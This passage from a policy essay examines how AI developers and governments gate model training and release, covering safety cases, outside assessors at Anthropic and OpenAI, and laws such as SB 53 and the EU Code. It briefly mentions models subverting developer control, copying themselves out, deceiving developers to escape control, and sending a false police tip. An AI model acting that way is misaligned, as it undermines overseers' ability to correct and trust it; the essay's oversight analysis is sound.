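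Gating internal use deals with part of that problem. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to its safety overview. Anthropic's retired goal was more permissive. The official in charge of Anthropic's policy could, and usually would, let staff use a new model temporarily before its alignment audit was complete, if the audit followed within a reasonable time.

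Anthropic's approach has some merit, since early use by staff can reveal faults that an audit misses. The 54,000 coding tasks that OpenAI replayed came from its own staff's work, and they exposed problems that narrower tests had not. But if staff can start using the model before the audit ends, the audit is a check on a decision already made. As a compromise, staff could first try the model on copied data, without giving it important passwords, and widen its access only after the audit.

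Training is the hardest stage to gate. Before a run starts, there is no model to test, so the developer has to judge from earlier models and smaller runs. A mistaken halt is highly disruptive because it delays both the run and the models that build on it. If a requirement applies only after a capability has been measured, it comes too late for the training that produced that capability.

OpenAI's August monitoring rule avoids this problem. It applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. The company can compare a new model with one it already knows, so it doesn't have to decide that the new model is Critical before monitoring it. The rule will sometimes add the 20 per cent overhead to a harmless run, but that is a modest burden when the developer's own forecast might be wrong, as it was before the break-in.

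An ethics board must approve a study before the first volunteer enrols, since that is when someone could first get hurt. The equivalent moment for an AI model comes whenever it gains a new way to affect the world, such as running code, reaching the internet, using an employee's passwords or serving customers. A developer could put a gate before each of these steps. Most of these gates could be quick and largely automatic, with the longest review reserved for release and for access that is difficult to withdraw.

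Approval at the start is not enough, as Jesse Gelsinger's death showed. A model can gain new abilities during a training run, so whoever approves the run needs to get warnings as it proceeds and have the power to stop it.

Adding gates also adds steps that can turn into procedure. If staff must approve every use of a new tool by a model, they will soon approve requests without checking them. Technical controls should handle routine cases, as an environment without internet access does, and people should have to decide only when a finding could change what happens next. The first response to a doubtful finding should be easy enough to use at once, such as closer monitoring or restricted access. A halt to training can wait for stronger evidence, but the developer should decide in advance what evidence would justify a halt and how work could resume.

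## Writing the case for release and having it challenged

A developer that wants to pass a gate has to explain why it thinks the work is safe, and someone else needs a chance to challenge the explanation. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers set out the explanation in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. AI developers have begun to adopt this method, which can expose a weak argument before anyone relies on it. But it can also produce a thick file that nobody questions, as the British military discovered in 2006.

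### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four parts: a claim, an argument for it, the evidence behind the argument, and the doubts that remain. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, as summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits.

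Suppose a developer claims that selling a new model to the public will not enable people without laboratory training to make a dangerous virus. It argues first that novices fail at the laboratory work even with the model's help, and second that classifiers block most of the requests that would help them. Its evidence is a laboratory trial for the first point and a jailbreaking contest for the second. The developer then states its doubts, which are that the trial had only 60 participants and used the previous model, and that the contest lasted two weeks, while a real attacker could take months.

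A critic can now attack each part separately. The critic might also notice that the two branches are less independent than they look. If the novices failed partly because the classifiers blocked their questions, a single good jailbreak would undermine both. A statement that the model "passed its biology evaluations" would give the critic much less to challenge.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air and crashed near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely escaped and reached a very hot air duct in a compartment next to the right wing. The compartment had no system for detecting or putting out a fire. Changes to the aircraft between the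 late 1960s and 1989 had gradually created the danger.

The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, completed in 2005, that should have caught the problem. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work for the ministry's Nimrod team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave the team the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ supported signing off the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. The safety case listed the danger of a fuel fire in that compartment, but rated it as unlikely enough to tolerate.

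Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. The case left so many hazards open that anyone could have seen it was unfinished before the crash, although an inquiry held afterwards can make the danger itself look more obvious than it was.

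The review also listed faults in military safety cases generally. Many were far too long, used language that few people could follow, and buried serious hazards among trivial ones. Project teams routinely paid contractors to write them and left out the people who operated the equipment. Authors searched old design records but gave too little attention to how the equipment had aged. Their effort was often out of proportion to the risk. They assumed from the start that the equipment was safe and treated compliance as the goal. Auditors checked only the process, and nobody kept the documents up to date.

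Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to look for danger. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. A short document can miss a hazard such as a hot duct as easily as a long one can, but more people will read it, including some who know about the hazard. He also wanted an independent airworthiness regulator, and the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

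### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 for reinforcement learning runs cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model was misaligned. The following details come from IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take both into account. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The company should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' answers.

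These guidelines would avoid several of the Nimrod errors. The people running the work own the safety case, so they can't leave it to a contractor. Runs pause automatically and need documentation before they continue, which makes it harder to write the case once and forget it. Any one reviewer can veto the work, so someone who has read the file can stop it even if the others have only skimmed it.

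But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to go ahead. Linking incidents to performance reviews could also encourage managers to keep quiet about them, unless the company rewards those who report problems early.

None of these measures deals with the assumption that the work is safe anyway. A research team whose last ten runs ended without an incident may assume this much as the Nimrod's engineers did, although ten clean runs are compatible with an incident rate of one in four. A safety case could counter this assumption by opening with the most plausible way the run could go badly wrong.

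OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warns that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation because each new level of AI capability brings emergent complexity. The warning is fair, but better science would not have helped much with the Nimrod. It was a familiar aircraft with decades of records, and its safety case failed because people did not look properly.

### Three ways to let outsiders in

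Outsiders are less likely to share a company's assumptions, but they depend on the company for evidence. Anthropic has let METR review parts of its Risk Reports. OpenAI has invited four organisations to work on its premises as embedded assessors. Researchers have also proposed regular audits of AI developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal.

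| | METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Proposed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Non-public evidence and, by autumn 2026, extensive internal data and interviews | Selected models, training records and internal tests, with limits on talking to staff | Model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, depending on the level of audit |
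| Timing | After the models are in use | During training and internal use | Periodic, after major changes, and continuous where possible |
| Right to publish | Yes, after redaction; Anthropic could also veto the first 2026 review | Yes, after redaction; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Summary or redacted version for the public, full report for the board |
| Who pays | METR took no payment in autumn 2026 but used free tokens | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing | Unsettled; the proposal calls for alternatives to payment by the developer |
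| Power to delay | None | None directly, but Transluce can go to a board committee | None directly; governments could make audits a condition of their contracts |

### What METR found at Anthropic

After a pilot review of a sabotage report in 2025, METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate.

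Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have answered "Unlikely", and the survey would have looked unanimous.

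Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up on only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if no one is pressured.

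METR also questioned the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction. More data would not fix this flaw, so it helps to separate the argument from the evidence.

METR was willing to call the risk very low because of evidence from elsewhere. This included its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. Some of the best evidence therefore came from releasing the model. That worked for Opus 4.6, but if a model were dangerous, this evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release it.

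The review led to corrections but, as far as outsiders can tell, did not change a decision. METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one respondent had not answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. By then, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

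METR's next assessment was more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though it was very unsure of the figure.

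The access made a difference because Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that the acceleration was below its threshold of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had seen both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

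METR could say publicly that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence was withheld, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

This assessment may have influenced Anthropic. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR published its assessment on 5 November, five days before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, though Anthropic attributed the declaration to its own expectations. So far, the reviews have had a clearer effect on Anthropic's public statements than on its actions.

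METR's reviews also covered only automated research. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

### Working inside OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to be present during development. It points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which testers can't judge from the model alone.

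On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November are more limited, and Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The four organisations have different jobs:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
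- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

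METR's task is closest to a real challenge, because METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run. Goodfire's task is closer to technical help. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work but welcomes the programme as a whole.

The limits on conversation are harder to defend. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen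 the relationships over time.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped an important check. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule makes sense because one employee's remark may be wrong, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

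Transluce has similar protection. It can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what OpenAI granted or refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions.

Transluce can also take its concerns to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. The assessors can't stop a model themselves, but OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. No findings from the pilot seem to have appeared by early December, so nobody yet knows whether the committee would act on them.

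### The October dismissals

An assessor also needs employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI said on 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the pilot, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

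The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

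Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who isn't sure what counts as sensitive now has a strong reason to say nothing to an assessor. The list of pre-approved employees may reassure the people on it that they are allowed to talk, but it doesn't help an engineer on another team who has noticed a problem.

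OpenAI could reduce the fear by writing down what employees may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith. A direct line from employees to the board committee would help when the rules are unclear. OpenAI could do both without settling the dispute about the three researchers.

### When the challenger depends on the challenged

An outside review can itself become a formality when the reviewer depends on repeat business, as commercial institutional review boards (IRBs) do. A drug company that needs ethics approval for a study can hire one of these for-profit boards, which is usually paid whether or not it approves the study. The board therefore gains nothing directly from approving, but the company can send its later studies to a competitor if the board has a reputation for being difficult.

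In 2002 the FDA considered making researchers tell a review board about earlier reviews of the same study, so that they could not quietly try another board after a rejection. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it saw too little evidence of a problem to justify a rule. In a debate in *PLoS Medicine* that year, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel defended for-profit boards, while Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott opposed them. As defenders point out, university boards also have financial interests, since their employers want research grants. It is still unclear whether for-profit boards are more lenient.

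AI evaluators could face this pressure more strongly, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, while a commercial IRB that loses one client can find others. Declining payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR and Transluce still need the developers to invite them back. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. It may reasonably check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a company could use the same power to keep out its toughest critics.

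METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence that an unpaid reviewer can remain critical. METR published an unfavourable verdict on the evidence in the February report, and Anthropic still gave it much deeper access that autumn. But one good relationship between two organisations is a weak basis for a system, because either could change its mind.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between jobs at auditors and developers. Auditors would choose their own measures, and their findings would lapse when the underlying assumptions no longer held. The proposal also defines four levels of assurance, ranging from the best of current practice to a level at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors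 work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system but also have much of the relevant experience.

The paper warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" and recommends a body to oversee the auditors. That would help only if the body examined the auditors' judgements, rather than concentrating on paperwork as federal inspectors of IRBs often have. It could, for example, give the evidence from a few finished audits to a second team and compare the conclusions.

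Developers could also strengthen their own internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report directly to the board and check matters such as release gates and the powers to override them. Internal auditors should get sensitive information more easily than outsiders, but they are less independent. They would also have to work quickly, because major models come out about every 110 days and an annual audit could come after three releases.

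Even good reviewers achieve little if nobody has to respond to them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could promise not to release a model until the person responsible for the decision has answered every serious objection in writing. Waiting about three weeks for an outside challenge is feasible. METR began its formal review of the February report on 6 March and sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March, 19 days later. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing it, which is longer than such a wait would take.

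## Writing gates into law without fixing their contents

A law that requires a company to follow its own safety policy makes it an offence to break the promises in that policy. This gives the company a stronger reason to keep them, but also a reason to make fewer promises, word them loosely and document everything it does. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have mostly accepted this risk, because AI changes too quickly for them to write the thresholds and tests themselves.

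### How companies respond when promises bind

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer breaks its own published framework, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies.

If this law had applied to Anthropic in 2024, the company would clearly have violated it by finishing its evaluations three days late, because its policy set a deadline. Its weak elicitation was a more serious lapse but would have been much harder to penalise, because the policy set no clear standard for it. A cautious lawyer would have advised the company to delete the deadline and keep the policy vague about elicitation.

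If a framework contains 20 dated promises and the company has a 10 per cent chance of missing each one, it can expect two violations and up to $2 million in fines. If it promises to act "at appropriate intervals" instead, it can expect almost no violations. The fines hardly matter to a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, California's threshold for large developers, but an official finding that it broke a safety law could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Some universities responded to the same incentive when they limited their federal assurances to federally funded research.

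Anthropic has dealt with the problem by keeping two documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of good practice, which may go further than the law or differ from it. Two months later it removed the voluntary policy's commitment to pause.

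The timing is weak evidence that companies promise less once their promises bind them. Karnofsky attributed the change to security requirements that Anthropic could not meet in time, and a separate compliance document should have reduced the legal pressure on the voluntary one. Keeping the two documents separate lets Anthropic set ambitious goals without risking a fine, but it also lets the company advertise promises that differ from the ones the state enforces.

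Fortune reported in February 2026 that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model rated High on cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act alone for long periods, and that it had complied. The dispute depended on how to read the framework, which is a poor way to judge whether the model was dangerous.

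The law's effect on other frameworks is hard to determine. Google DeepMind and Meta have loosened theirs, but competition could explain that equally well. Since August 2026, OpenAI has published stricter rules for training in separate announcements, and it isn't clear whether those rules are part of the framework that California can enforce.

California's law has obtained some information that voluntary policies did not. In July 2025, no major developer published risk assessments for models that it used only internally, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Large developers must now send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of such assessments, usually every three months. The July 2025 version of the bill would have made companies publish them, but the final law keeps them confidential. According to the California Legislature's summary of the law, people can't obtain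 them through a public-records request.

### What each regime checks

A regulator can check whether a document exists, whether the company followed it, or whether following it reduced risk. The four main regimes differ in which of these checks they include.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law since January 2026 | Law from January 2027 | A way to comply with the EU's AI Act, enforceable from August 2026 | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
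| Left to the company | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | The same, described in more detail | The acceptable level of risk, and how to meet minimum standards for testing and security | Standards for controls, and the choice of auditor |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Expected for most new models | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
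| What it checks | Document exists and company followed it | Document exists and company followed it | Both of these, and partly whether tests and safeguards are adequate | Whether controls work, but with no enforcement |

SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover a list of subjects, including how the company assesses catastrophic risks and protects its model weights, but it doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The blog post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that none of the state laws it surveys sets a substantive standard for a model to meet before release. A company with an undemanding framework can therefore comply fully with the law.

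The state also has limited means of checking compliance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, reports that California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it. Developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The law protects employees who report violations, and they may be the state's best source of information about a company's broken promises.

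Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline than California's and higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million. Its first version required outside evaluation, but that requirement met fierce opposition and the final text omits it. Illinois has since made such evaluation compulsory, so it may eventually be possible to compare the states.

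The EU Code comes closest to regulating the gate itself. A company that signs it must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may proceed with a model only if the model meets them. The Code also sets minimum standards that the company can't waive. Evaluators should have enough time, staff and computing power and, where security allows, access to a version of the model with few safeguards. Security measures must address threats from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. An outside evaluator should test each new model, unless the company can show that the model is similar to an existing one and at least as safe.

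These standards address faults that have occurred, such as weak elicitation and rushed testing. But the company still makes the first judgement about what counts as adequate. The European Commission can request information and access to the model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies may also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in another way that they comply with the Act.

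### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company will monitor its models during training and use. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will also assess it, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

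On paper, the accord is more ambitious than SB 53, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls work and the board committee brings the findings to people with power. But none of its four layers requires a company to hold a model back. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

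On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

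The order of these dates is a problem because companies may hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, and if one requires only that a monitor be switched on, an auditor can confirm that without finding out whether the monitor catches anything. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took about eleven weeks, so an audit that starts in January may not finish until spring, after the company has released another model. The signatories could avoid these problems by agreeing on a shared detection standard and promising not to release a major model until the auditor has reported.

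### A federal gate with unpublished criteria

The federal government has meanwhile intervened directly in releases. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. An adviser to the president then spoke of releasing such models only after companies had "proven" them safe. The executive order of 2 June was milder and set up only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's aims as promoting innovation and hardening computer systems against attack.

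Ten days later, according to CSIS, the government used its power over exports to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "De facto" licensing is a fair description, because a company that can lose its best product overnight has good reason to treat a voluntary scheme as compulsory.

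In August, officials went through the completed scheme with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a consultant's blog post (Goryachev, 2026), reports that companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release and that the threshold for doing so is classified. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme.

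There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A detailed threshold for hacking could reveal which attacks American agencies can't stop. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to score just below the limit. Officials may also rely on intelligence about a foreign government, which they could not publish without exposing the source.

These arguments are strongest for the test questions and the intelligence. They are weaker for a general description of the threshold, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own for years. They hardly apply to the rules about who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can appeal.

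Secrecy also prevents developers from preparing safeguards for a requirement they haven't seen, and smaller companies that haven't been briefed are at an even greater disadvantage. Outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. Basu calls Amodei a "bogeyman" to Trump's supporters, so when the government acted against Anthropic, people were bound to suspect a political motive, even though Mythos's abilities were a plausible reason.

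Most importantly, outsiders can't apply the drift test. The government blocked two models on 12 June and Anthropic restored them 19 days later, but the public doesn't know what finding justified the block or what had changed by July. New safeguards may have reduced a serious danger, or the two sides may simply have reached a deal. The government could publish the general threshold, the procedure and a yearly count of the models it delayed or changed, and show the classified evidence to a congressional committee.

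### Trusting companies and verifying what they report

California's rationale is more open. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how to put this into practice.

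Singer and colleagues start from a dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know most about the technology, so they design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and want California to develop more capacity for evaluation, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

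This is a good reason to leave a gate's contents open at first, but so far California has trusted developers much more than it has checked them. Its newer laws on AI auditors don't require developers to be audited, and the compulsory register of auditors doesn't start until 2029. The study's contributors know the system well, though some now have a stake in it. One has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a third OpenAI.

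The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It is less clear how long the law should require only transparency. On 18 November 2026, eight days after the Carnegie study appeared, California published recommendations that go much further, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent checks throughout training and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are still proposals. One of the most controversial provisions of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down,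 and SB 53 left it out.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would be a true gate, but its officials might become too cautious because, like ethics boards, they would probably get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one.

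The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm by whatever method works, so legislators don't have to choose the method. But liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes, because the damage could far exceed what the company can pay. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

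In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a managed pace of development. A law that binds every American developer would address the objection that a company pausing alone only helps its rivals. It could also protect the companies that are already ahead, so legislators should be wary of taking the details from any one of them.

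### Keeping the law up to date

Legislators can write an expiry date into a rule, which forces them to review it. The Common Rule of 1991 had no expiry date, and its first major revision took general effect 28 years later. But if a divided legislature fails to renew a law, people lose its protection even if it was working, so it is safer to let only the details expire.

SB 53's computing threshold is a good candidate for a detail that the law should leave open to revision. The law covers developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with one-eighth as much computing, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would fall outside SB 53 but still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The EU can also designate smaller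 models individually.

Another option is to put the duty in the law and let a technical body update the standards. The EU has done roughly this with its Code. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks were more specific about AI, but often left out why the company had chosen its thresholds or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards call for such reasons, but they are abstract, and the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards only every five years. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times between reviews.

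A specialised body could move faster. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of one of the state's auditing bills would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards and set procedures for suspending auditors. Such a body would need experts, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate. It should publish its reasons for each change so outsiders can judge whether it was responding to new evidence or only to lobbying.

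Officials should have the power to inspect raw test results, rerun tests and question the people who made the decision, rather than rely on documents alone. This power achieves little without enough skilled staff. OHRP, for example, can inspect any organisation it oversees but has only enough staff to inspect a handful each year. A regulator with few inspectors would do better to examine two or three release decisions thoroughly than to check every company's paperwork.

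All of these options work better if companies have to report outcomes. Legislators need to know whether a rule is worth renewing, standard-setters need to know which tests missed a danger, and inspectors need to know where to look. Present reporting duties are too narrow. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury or a model deceiving its developer to escape control. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a similar incident might not qualify. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits such incidents better.

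California's deadline also runs from the day the company discovers the incident. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, and a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the time before discovery. A company that monitors its models less will also discover fewer incidents to report. The law should therefore require a minimum level of monitoring, and penalise companies for hiding incidents rather than for having them. Companies should also report near misses and how many tasks their models performed, because ten incidents in a million tasks call for a very different response from ten in a billion.

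## Checking whether an existing gate still works

A gate can stop working without anyone changing its rules, so the people who run it need to audit it periodically. A full audit has five steps: log what the evidence changes, trace each requirement to a harm, submit deliberately flawed cases, compare past predictions with later incidents, and remove or randomise whatever shows no effect. The audit starts with the steps that take the least work and leaves any removals until the end.

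### Log what the evidence changes

Before opening the evidence, each reviewer writes down the decision they expect to make. Afterwards, they write down their final decision and any finding that changed their mind. The auditor counts the changes, including new conditions and refusals, but leaves out those that only corrected paperwork.

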